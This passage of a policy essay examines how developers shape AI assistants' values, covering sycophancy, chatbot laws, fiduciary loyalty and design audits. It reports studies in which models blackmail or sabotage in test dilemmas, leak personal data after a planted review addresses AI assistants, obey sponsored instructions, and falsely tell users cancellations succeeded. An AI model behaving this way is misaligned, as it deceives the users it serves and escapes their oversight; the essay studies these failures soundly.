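In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download, run on their own machines and modify. Users can train the refusals out of it, and the company can't recall the copies. Moonshot therefore tried to limit what the model learned. It removed cyber-related data from the training text and practice exercises but kept general coding skills, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

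The danger to other people was real. British and American government agencies had tested the previous model, Kimi K3, on a simulated company network. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports their conclusion that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once somebody directed it and gave it network access.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's own test of how well models exploit real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the older K3 solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement since K3, and the released model is still far better at hacking than K3.

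That is a modest safeguard, but it is a clear example of value-shaping that leaves opinions alone. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's network gets less help, and the cuts don't concern abortion or gun control.

The cuts also take some help away from honest users, such as an engineer who tests her own company's security. Moonshot itself argues that open models let more organisations find the holes in their software. Cognitive liberty includes the freedom to use tools, so this loss matters. A developer may be able to reduce it with a training method that confines dangerous knowledge to separate modules, which the developer can switch on or off. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a July 2026 study of this method. A vetted security firm could then have a model with the hacking module switched on.

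Some limits that protect other people also affect the expression of opinions. For example, a model that refuses to write a call for the murder of an ethnic group is refusing to help express a political view. Like refusing to explain nerve agents, this does not change the user's beliefs, and the developer can easily say who might get hurt.

### Making the model itself trustworthy

An assistant that can send emails and spend money has to behave well when its user isn't watching. In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues give the highest priority to a narrow kind of safety, which requires Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to correct it or shut it down. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task and requires models to accept shutdown.

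Experiments at Anthropic suggest that it would be difficult for a developer to train a model to accept oversight and leave ethics to the user, even though oversight has nothing to do with issues like gun control.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) aimed to stop models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. Each test gave the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, chose the unethical way 22% of the time on average.

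The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, which reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. They then trained it on quite different conversations, in which the user faced the dilemma and asked for advice. Typically, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight. The model's own misbehaviour fell to about 1%, with a tenth as much training text.

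The content of the advice seems to have mattered a lot. As a last step in preparing the examples, the researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution. When they skipped this step, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. The rewriting may also have improved the answers in other ways, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the values. But it does suggest that a model can't learn to behave well from practice at giving just any advice.

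This complicates a partial shield. One of the practice scenarios involved a request for help arbitrating a copyright dispute about AI-generated content, a politically contested subject. A developer that trains a model this way could easily teach it opinions on public questions along with honesty. It would be useful to know whether advice that avoids contested subjects works equally well.

The findings are worse for a full shield, because removing the developer's values would leave the user with a model shaped by internet text, rather than a blank one to fill with their own values. Kutasov and colleagues think that a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text wherever its safety training has gaps, and that much of what it learned about AI came from science fiction. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training a model on a large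 set of documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

This evidence comes from invented scenarios and models that Anthropic has since replaced. Training on cases similar to the test also raised test scores without improving results on separate audits. Lindsey (2026) warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Case studies Anthropic published in July 2026 describe newer models from several developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

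A developer can therefore reasonably argue that safety requires some training in general ethics, even though nobody knows how much is needed or how well it works. The argument doesn't extend to every value the developer might want to add. For example, evidence that ethical advice reduces blackmail gives no reason to think that favouring gun control makes a model safer.

### When the assistant simply agrees

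Agreeing with a user also changes her beliefs, so an assistant that took its values from her and agreed with her wherever it could would not fully protect her from influence.

OpenAI learned this in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that aimed to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), the model also supported outright delusions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update after three days.

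OpenAI had not planned this behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that training had given too much weight to the "thumbs up" that users click when they like an answer. In a sense, users had chosen the behaviour through these clicks, though many disliked it.

Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In their experiments, participants who discussed a real quarrel with a flattering model became surer that they were right, were less willing to make up, and trusted that model more.

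The effect extends to politics. In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje and colleagues had 3,285 people talk to chatbots about political topics. Chatbots that agreed with them made their opinions more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. People thought the agreeable chatbots were unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased. A user who asked for an assistant without its developer's opinions would probably like an agreeable one and not suspect that it was changing her views.

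The evidence on delusions is thinner and consists mostly of news reports and lawsuits. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Kartik Chandra and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to simulate a user who weighs every piece of evidence perfectly. Even this user could become confident of something false when the chatbot chose its replies to please him. This could still happen when the chatbot stated only true facts, because it could choose which ones to mention. It could also happen when the user knew that the chatbot might be flattering him, which further weakens the case for a disclosure rule. A simulation can't show how often this happens to real people.

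A developer that releases a flattering model can't easily claim not to have known about the problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner include sycophancy among the failures that public tests can already measure. AI agents found training methods that significantly reduced all ten failures studied. A developer has to decide how readily its assistant should disagree with users, and relying on users' thumbs-up ratings is one way of deciding.

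### Protecting lonely and distressed users

Several legislatures have passed laws for situations where the user may be at risk. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, covers chatbots that remember a user and maintain a personal relationship with her. The operator must have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service. It must also remind her at least every three hours during a continuing conversation that she is not talking to a human.

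California's law came into force in January 2026. Operators must publish their procedure for dealing with suicidal users. If they know a user is a child, they must also suggest a break every three hours and take steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. Users injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. LexBlog (2026) reports that Georgia enacted a chatbot law in the spring of 2026 and five more chatbot bills passed a committee stage in California in May, including one on pauses during a crisis.

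China's internet regulator published draft rules on humanlike AI services in December 2025. Under the draft, providers must suggest a break after two hours of continuous use and have a human take over the conversation if a user threatens suicide. They may not design services to replace human relationships or make people dependent.

A reminder to take a break doesn't promote a position on a political issue such as gun control. Bye and Kuhlmann's charge of paternalism is somewhat persuasive when a developer ends a conversation or withdraws a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but it is weak when the developer only shows a message that the user can ignore.

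Protecting users sometimes means taking a position on what they believe. Suppose a man tells his assistant that his neighbours are reading his thoughts and asks how to make them stop. The developer has to decide in advance whether the model may go along with this. A model trained to disagree would contradict a belief he holds strongly, which he didn't ask it to do. The developer can still reasonably call this a harm limit, because he or his neighbours could get hurt, and a model that agreed would influence him at least as much.

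### Improving the user's choices

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, argue that AI should help people flourish as well as prevent harm. They accept that this becomes paternalism if the developer decides what a good life is. They therefore distinguish "consented guidance", in which a user authorises the system to help her act on her own deeper goals, from "technocratic imposition". A user who just wants an assistant that follows instructions should be able to have one.

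Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who co-wrote *Nudge*, goes further with what he calls choice engines, which are AI systems that know a person's circumstances and usual mistakes. They steer her towards the car, insurance or medical treatment she would choose if she were well informed and free of bias, but leave every other option open. According to Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, his paper "Liberal AI" starts from the traditional argument that people should be left alone because they know their own situation best. If an AI knows it better, that argument becomes weaker. Sunstein also recognises that self-interested designers could manipulate people, and he wants regulation.

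The Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for technologists, thinks he has left out half of the liberal tradition. John Stuart Mill also believed that judgement, like a muscle, develops through use. A woman who accepts the engine's recommendation on every important decision for ten years can still opt out, but she may no longer be able to judge when she should.

The essay cites an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, in which high-school students who practised with ChatGPT did 48% better on the exercises but 17% worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm, so the loss of skill depends on how the developer designs the tool. The loss is also much more serious in some areas than in others. Few people would want to lose the ability to decide whether to change careers, but many would be happy to stop comparing insurance policies.

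A second objection in the essay is harder to answer. The engine corrects choices an unbiased person wouldn't make, so somebody has to decide which choices those are. If a woman spends her savings on a long holiday, the engine has to treat this either as a failure of self-control or as a sign that she values the holiday more than a bigger pension, and no fact about her finances can settle which it is. After she has followed the engine's advice for years, her tastes may also have changed to match its model of her, which would make its advice look correct.

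A developer cannot justify a choice engine as a harm limit, because a person who buys a mediocre car has not been injured. The developer therefore needs the user's request. Under the distinction that Laukkonen and colleagues draw, arguing against a holiday is guidance if the user has asked for help saving for retirement, but steering if the engine was on when she first opened the app, even if the developer meant well. One click on the first day should not authorise ten years of influence over everything, so her consent would have to cover a particular goal and be easy to withdraw.

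### What users may change for themselves

Users could also choose an assistant's values directly. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, propose three levels of control:

1. The law sets outer limits, for example against child abuse material and incitement to genocide.
2. Within those limits, each company sets its own, according to its ethics, its strategy or its commercial interests.
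3. Users freely adapt whatever remains.

Choices at a lower level cannot override limits set at a higher one. This arrangement leaves most political questions to the company. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, one developer lets users align a model with far-left or far-right values, while another allows only centrist positions.

Under a partial shield, that choice would pass to the user. The religious woman could then ask for an assistant with the values of her church. It would be different if the software guessed her religion from her messages and adjusted its answers without telling her. Kirk and colleagues also distinguish stated preferences from inferred ones, and connect the inferred ones with a greater risk of profiling. They worry that personalised models will confirm what people already believe, and the experiments by Rathje and colleagues suggest they were right. A user can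 consent to an assistant that shares her politics without wanting it to make her more extreme. A developer could let her choose the assistant's starting values and still train it to mention strong counterarguments, though some users would want to switch that off too.

OpenAI and Anthropic already have written rules meant to leave opinions to their users. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to help people, "not flatter them". Askell and colleagues want Claude to be fair in the eyes of "people across the political spectrum". When someone wants to do something legal that endangers only himself, they tell Claude to "err on the side of their autonomy". They also suggest that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing a person in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing. Where the evidence is clear, they tell Claude to state the facts plainly, so it does not have to treat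 every claim as open.

The companies can rewrite these rules, but the rules are still useful evidence about what safety requires. If two leading developers believe they can make a safe assistant that doesn't push political opinions, a third would struggle to show that its own assistant must push them to be safe.

### Stretching the word "safety"

Critics of harm limits fear that a developer could call almost anything a safety measure, and the field's use of the word gives them some grounds. Laukkonen and colleagues list eleven categories of harm that AI companies and regulators commonly treat as safety matters. These include weapons, violence and hacking, but also misinformation, bias and election interference. A developer that disliked arguments against gun control could classify them as misinformation. But the list also includes manipulation, so a developer that covertly steered its users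 would fail by the same standard.

China's draft rules on humanlike AI combine safety requirements with political ones. They protect lonely users, but they also require providers to use training data that fit "core socialist values" and prohibit content that damages the nation's honour. Appeals to truth can also serve as cover for political values. X instructed Grok in a guideline to give "truthful" insights, and the guideline tilted its answers on abortion.

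One way to keep a developer from stretching the meaning of safety is to make it explain how the injury would happen. A developer might argue that guns kill people, so a persuasive post against gun control leads to deaths. But the post can lead to deaths only if it convinces voters, who elect politicians, who then vote against the law. Each of those people is free to disagree. A working cyberattack, by contrast, doesn't need to convince anyone. If an injury can happen only because other people freely change their minds about public policy, preventing it amounts to controlling opinion.

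Incitement is an exception, since a call to burn down a mosque tonight also works by persuading people. American constitutional law allows punishment for such speech only when the speaker intends to provoke lawless action that is imminent and likely. A harm limit could use the same test, which would cover very little ordinary political argument.

Another useful test is to reverse the politics of a request and see whether the model treats it the same way. If a model refuses to invent statistics for a post against gun control, it should also refuse to invent them for a post in favour. Outsiders can run this test without knowing what the developer intended, much as Tsirtsis and colleagues compared edits to posts on both sides. An imbalance doesn't prove steering, because one side of a debate may make more false claims than the other, but the developer should still have to explain the imbalance.

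Developers have the most reason to disguise rules that serve the company. Some business choices are harmless, such as a polite house style or a refusal to write erotica. But if a developer stops its model from criticising a government because it wants a contract, it is protecting its revenue, even if it calls the rule a safety rule. It would have trouble naming anyone the criticism could injure.

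Both tests leave some cases in which safety and opinion overlap. A mother who asks whether to vaccinate her child against measles may have read that the vaccine causes autism. That claim is false, and acting on it could kill her child or another one. In some places, believing it is also part of a political identity. An assistant that corrects her is both protecting children and changing an opinion, and the developer could easily explain the injury that the correction is meant to prevent. The developer would have a much weaker case for training the assistant to tell her that vaccination should be compulsory, because people who agree on the medical facts can still disagree about that.

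## Duties of loyalty and design rules for personal AI

No general law requires an AI assistant to serve its user, so a company can promote sponsored novels through its assistant without a safety reason. A lawyer, by contrast, must act for the client's benefit when advising them to settle a case, and may not take a secret payment from the other side. Several scholars want the companies behind AI assistants to have a similar duty of loyalty.

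### What a lawyer owes a client

The duty of loyalty covers people who act for someone else when that person can't check every decision. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a buyer who is told to get 100 widgets for $10,000 and finds them for $9,000. He may not charge his client $10,000 and keep the difference, even though the client was willing to pay that much and might never find out.

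A client doesn't have to prove a loss to show a breach of the duty of loyalty. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a Stanford University policy brief, points out that a lawyer who uses what a client has told her to trade shares breaches the duty whether or not the client suffers. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) makes the same point about a trustee who invests trust money in a business she profits from. She is in breach even if the business succeeds, because she had a stake in the decision.

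A duty of loyalty would remove a serious obstacle for AI users. The EU's ban on manipulation requires significant harm, and a woman who changed her mind about gun control can't prove that her assistant caused the change. Under a duty of loyalty, she would instead have to show that the company let its own interests shape the assistant's advice. That could also be difficult, but a court could order the company to hand over its records.

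### The $425 offer

Riedl and Desai apply the duty of loyalty to a shopper who asks an AI agent for an item under $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys the more expensive one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the seller. This leaves the shopper $25 worse off, and a human buying on her behalf would have broken the duty by doing the same. She has no obvious reason to complain, though, because she got what she wanted at a price she had accepted.

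Current models readily behave like this when their instructions encourage it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models and found that most would recommend a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiment on twelve models, ten of them open-weight. Each model played the assistant on a booking site that had sponsorship agreements with three airlines. A user who wanted to fly to Mumbai could choose between two flights with similar schedules, a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 and another at $500 to $700. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials.

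When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, that fell to 1%. This defence takes little effort, but it only helps people who think of asking, and it requires something to compare, such as a price. In another test, the models had instructions to promote payday lenders, and the user was in financial distress. The two OpenAI models, both old, promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 95.8% of theirs.

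The researchers wrote these instructions themselves, so the results don't show that any shopping assistant on the market is disloyal. Outsiders would have trouble finding out whether one is. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping draws on a customer's whole shopping history, and according to Genasci Smith and colleagues, Amazon doesn't tell customers how it weighs its own products and advertisers against the alternatives.

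### Turning loyalty into a rule for AI

In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) made an early proposal for loyalty in assistants such as Siri and Alexa. They called a system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones transparent and puts the user's interests first. They doubted that disclosure alone would work, because companies would either bury the notices in terms of use or show them so often that people dismissed them, as many do with privacy notices.

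Genasci Smith and colleagues have a further objection to relying on disclosure. A shopper can't judge an agent's choice if she never sees the offers it rejected. They want four obligations on developers and on the companies that deploy agents:

1. Disclose referral fees and other business relationships that could influence the agent.
2. Don't steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially damage the users' interests.
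3. Use the data only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else.
4. Get her approval before certain high-stakes actions.

The second obligation would forbid the $450 purchase even if the company had disclosed its deal, at least if a court thought $25 was material. Congress would have to pass a law to create these duties, because existing law on agents assumes that the client directly controls the agent. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would ban agents from benefiting their provider to the user's detriment, but he has released it only for discussion.

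The proposal is deliberately limited to agents that act on a user's behalf, starting with health care and finance. An assistant that spends someone's money would eventually be covered, but one that only edits their posts about gun control probably would not.

### A political lean as a conflict of interest

Suppose a woman asks her assistant to help her decide how to vote in a referendum on a gun control law. The assistant finds good arguments on both sides but tells her mainly about those in favour, because its developer supports the law. As with the $425 offer, she doesn't learn what it left out.

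The comparison is weaker for her loss. Everyone agrees that $425 is a better price than $450, but a court couldn't say she had cast the worse vote. The complaint therefore has to be about the company's reasons and secrecy, and Lange's version of the duty covers both. He argues that companies take on duties to users when they design assistants that invite long-term reliance, and he divides these duties into loyalty, care, good faith and candour.

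Which duty the company broke depends on how the lean arose. If the developer adopted it to win a government contract, it put its own interest first and broke the duty of loyalty. If it added the lean later out of conviction, it broke the duty of good faith, much like a trustee who lets her ideology decide how she invests. But Lange gives developers wide freedom over an assistant's initial design, because users sign up for the assistant as it is. If the lean was there from the start, the woman's complaint is that nobody told her, which is a matter of candour. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, suggests a way for companies to tell users, such as having Grok remind them who owns it when they ask about Elon Musk.

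An accidental political lean falls under the duty of care. Lange thinks a developer must look for patterns of harm that users can't see, and breaches the duty if it could have found one but didn't look. He has delusions and dependence in mind, but his reasoning extends naturally to an assistant that reverses the stance of people's political posts. A developer could then no longer protect itself by not measuring the lean.

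### When the developer's ethics cost the user money

Riedl and Desai change the shopping example to show how loyalty can conflict with a developer's values. An agent has to buy a phonograph for under $500 and finds two identical ones. It picks the more expensive one because that seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause the agent's training favours. They argue that the developer has imposed its own definition of harmlessness, and that a human agent who did the same would breach their duty. In their view, agents should be loyal to the user unless that would break the law.

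That exception is too narrow to cover all the harm limits that safety requires. It covers help with chemical weapons, but not agreeing with a man who believes his neighbours are reading his thoughts, which is legal. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, gives another example, which Aguirre and colleagues discuss. A man has promised to have dinner with his wife and with the secretary-general on the same evening, so his assistant delays the secretary-general's plane. Russell uses the example to show that an assistant could stay within the law and still treat other people appallingly. Erickson would let an assistant refuse "highly unethical" requests as well as illegal ones, while still answering questions about vaping. But this would again let developers apply their own ethics, since some would call animal cruelty highly unethical.

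A loyal assistant can have harm limits, provided it refuses openly and doesn't secretly substitute its own choice. Under agency law, a person who declines a client's instruction must tell the client. If an assistant openly refuses to order from a certain seller, the user can still order for herself. But if it quietly pays $25 extra for animal welfare, it spends her money on somebody else's cause. The phonograph problem disappears if the assistant shows her both offers and mentions the seller's promise, and some users would gladly pay the difference.

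### An assistant with several masters

Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that the comparison with lawyers fails. Agency law assumes one client and one agent, but the company that trains a model, the company that hosts it, the business that builds an app on it and the user all shape what an AI agent does. The user can't see most of the others' instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules above those of a business that builds on the model, and both above the user's. Cheong and colleagues add that undivided loyalty to the user could be dangerous, because a fully loyal agent would ignore its safety limits. The threat of a lawsuit also doesn't deter software, which has no money or reputation to lose.

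These are strong reasons against treating the software as a lawyer, but they are weaker against the recent proposals, which put the duty on companies. Lange would divide the duty according to control, so whoever sets the training would be responsible for it. On that basis, X would be responsible for the slant that its guideline on "mainstream narratives" gave Grok's explanations, and the developer would be responsible for any slant that remained without the guideline.

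It can be hard to prove which company caused a particular answer. Cheong and colleagues suggest shifting the burden of proof to a company that controls the evidence. The EU's revised no-fault product liability rules already use presumptions to help people who lack the information to prove their case.

The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen made a criticism that is harder to answer. They were responding to an earlier proposal to treat online platforms as fiduciaries, who have legal duties like a lawyer's. According to Lange, they objected that platforms have a built-in conflict with their users, that nobody could enforce the duty on such a scale, and that a respectable label might take the place of stronger laws. A company that earns money when people keep talking to its assistant has the same conflict. Lange answers that the company must remove the conflict or keep it from influencing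 design, and must end the activity if it can do neither.

Aguirre and colleagues propose changing how the company earns its money. If people paid for the assistant through a subscription or the price of a phone, the company would earn money because they use it, whatever it recommends. The drawback is that loyal assistants might then go mainly to people who can afford them.

### How well agents resist outside pressure

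Even a company with no conflict of interest could supply an agent that serves its user badly. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on tasks such as booking a flight or renting a flat through a simulated website designed to serve interests other than the user's. Each agent had the user's instructions, notes on her preferences and 12 private details, including her Social Security number. To succeed, it had to place the right order, share only what the service needed, ask permission where she required it and report honestly.

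The models' success rates ranged from 2% to 82%. A simple rule-based program scored 100% without asking any unnecessary questions, so the tasks were solvable. The better models also tended to ask fewer unnecessary questions, which suggests that an agent can be faithful to users without interrupting them needlessly.

Requests for data caused the most harm. When a form included two "recommended" fields that the service didn't need, the share of agents that sent unnecessary details rose from 2.4% to 58%. Some pages carried a fake review with instructions for AI assistants to pass on personal details, and in 41% of those cases at least one detail reached the seller. Reminding two of the models of all the requirements raised their success rates by 9 and 5 percentage points, and filtering out the website's promotional material helped slightly less.

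Sponsored labels, by contrast, raised bookings of the promoted option only from 11% to 12%. Yet Qwen3.5-9B, one of the models in Liu's test, recommended the sponsored flight in 81% of trials in the experiment by Maier and colleagues. In that experiment, the sponsorship was in the assistant's own instructions, while in Liu's it was on another company's website. Models may obey their own company more than an outside one. But Liu's user had also told the agent to take the cheapest suitable option, which may have protected her.

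Clear instructions helped with cancelling subscriptions. When the user had ruled out special offers in advance, no agent accepted one or agreed to a pause instead of cancelling. Without that instruction, four of the models sometimes did. Agents failed to complete 440 cancellations that the website had obstructed, and in 184 of these they told the user that they had succeeded.

Other tests turn legal duties into events that a computer can check. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) and *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measure whether an agent reveals its user's secrets to an opponent, and Huang and colleagues also train models to protect those secrets better. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) checks a negotiating agent's log for breaches of five duties. It counts a breach of loyalty only when the agent accepts terms worse than the user's limit, so the $450 purchase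 would pass. A regulator that adopted such a test would also have to check whether the agent ignored better offers.

### Design rules and how to test them

A duty of loyalty tells a company whose side to be on, but engineers and regulators need rules they can check.

| Design rule | Position it mainly serves | How an outsider could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the platform's instructions | Disclosure rule | Run the model with the published text and compare its answers with the product's |
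| Check that edits keep the user's stance | Partial shield | Submit matched posts from both sides and count the reversals |
| Separate harm limits from opinions and tone | Partial shield | Change the opinion setting and see whether the refusals change |
| Give notice before changing values | Disclosure rule | Repeat the same questions every week and look for unannounced shifts |
| Let users control and move their memory | All three, by making it easier to leave | Delete a fact and see whether it still affects the answers |
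| Run the model on the user's device | Full shield, but only partly | Disconnect the device and check that the model still works unchanged |

Publishing an AI's instructions takes little effort and lets other people check them. Researchers could trace the slant in "Explain this post" to one of four guidelines because X had published them all. Companies may object that their instructions are trade secrets or would help people get around safeguards, so a regulator might let them withhold a few lines. Most users will never read the published instructions. The DISARM trial found that live warnings reach people better, but its interface already had information about the AI's aim.

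The auditors would also have to publish their methods. When Maier and colleagues first rebuilt the flight experiment from its written description, the sponsored flight seemed to win only 4.7% of the time. They had given the model that classified the answers too little room to finish, so it marked every answer as unclear. A company could use a mistake like this to dismiss a whole audit.

A stance check compares the position a post takes before and after editing. If the position has changed too much, the software tries again or asks the user. It could also pick the closest of several drafts, as Röttger and colleagues did, although writers liked the results less. The extra drafts cost money, and the model that compares them may miss sarcasm or be biased itself.

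Auditors could use the test in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) for questions that users ask the assistant directly. The assistant receives the same request about opposing subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, and another model scores its answers for even treatment and helpfulness. Both scores are necessary because a model that avoided politics would treat both sides evenly but be unhelpful. GPT-5.5 scored 38% for even treatment and 76% for helpfulness.

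Phan and colleagues also count it as manipulation when a model uncritically takes whatever side the request invites. This makes sense when a user asks an open question, but not when they ask for a one-sided post.

A developer would separate harm limits from opinions by keeping a short list of refusals that nobody can switch off and letting users set the rest. Many people will never open the settings, so the developer's defaults would remain influential. The separation may also be imperfect inside the model, since Anthropic's experiments suggest that models learn safe behaviour partly through general ethics. The developer would therefore need to repeat its safety tests under different opinion settings.

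Advance notice of a change gives people time to object or leave. Lange reports that after an unannounced update to the companion app Replika, the share of posts about mental health in its user community rose about fivefold. He wants developers to explain important changes in advance, allow a transition period and let users keep their history. Lange considers it a breach of good faith for a developer to make an assistant argue with users more for their own good, even if the developer is right and has announced the change. The developer should consider offering the new behaviour as an option. Changes to prevent abuse are acceptable if safety is the real reason.

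Running two versions during the transition costs money, and a fixed notice period could delay urgent repairs. If OpenAI had needed to give a month's notice before withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o, people would have used it for a month longer. Developers would have to give notice of urgent repairs afterwards. They also can't announce a shift in a model's behavior that they haven't noticed. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of Maier's trials, compared with about 71% implied by the original study, and the researchers think OpenAI had probably changed the model behind the name.

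Users could more easily control what an assistant remembers about them if a separate service stored it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents*, a project with Consumer Reports, is developing a protocol that connects assistants such as ChatGPT to outside memory managers. A user who disliked her assistant's politics could then switch to another without losing years of notes. But a single store of everything she has told an assistant would attract thieves, and Liu's results suggest that many agents would enter parts of it into any form with a field for them. The service would have to release only the information each task requires.

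Auditors shouldn't rely on what the assistant says about its own memory. Cheong and colleagues describe an agent that told a researcher it had deleted certain names. It had removed them from a stored file, but they were still in the current conversation.

### What open weights leave in place

Someone who runs an open-weight model on her own computer gets more control than any of the other rules would give her. No company can read her conversations, add hidden instructions or retire the model. But she needs suitable hardware and some technical skill, and small models serve their users much worse. In Liu's test, the smallest Gemma 4 model succeeded 10% of the time and the largest 82%.

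A person who runs a model locally may have nobody to hold responsible, since Lange leaves such models outside his account of developers' duties. The developer can't repair her copy or stop her from removing its limits on harm.

But the model she downloads still reflects other people's values, even when she runs it at home. Its weights are the numbers that training produced, so they reflect both what the developer taught it and the leanings of its training text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that models' political behaviour correlates strongly with their training data.

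Outsiders can alter these values with more training. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 avoids subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how independent groups got it to answer by training it on factual answers or by removing the parts of the model most tied to the censorship. The altered versions kept most of their abilities. Still, the article rejects the idea that the censorship hid a "neutral core".

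Phan and colleagues retrained Alibaba's open model Qwen3-14B on roughly a thousand political prompts. Its score for even treatment rose from 21% to 62%, higher than that of any leading model they tested. During training, they used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge which answers were balanced, based on a list of manipulative techniques they had drawn up. For users who download the retrained model, this replaces some of Alibaba's influence on political questions with the researchers' and Google's.
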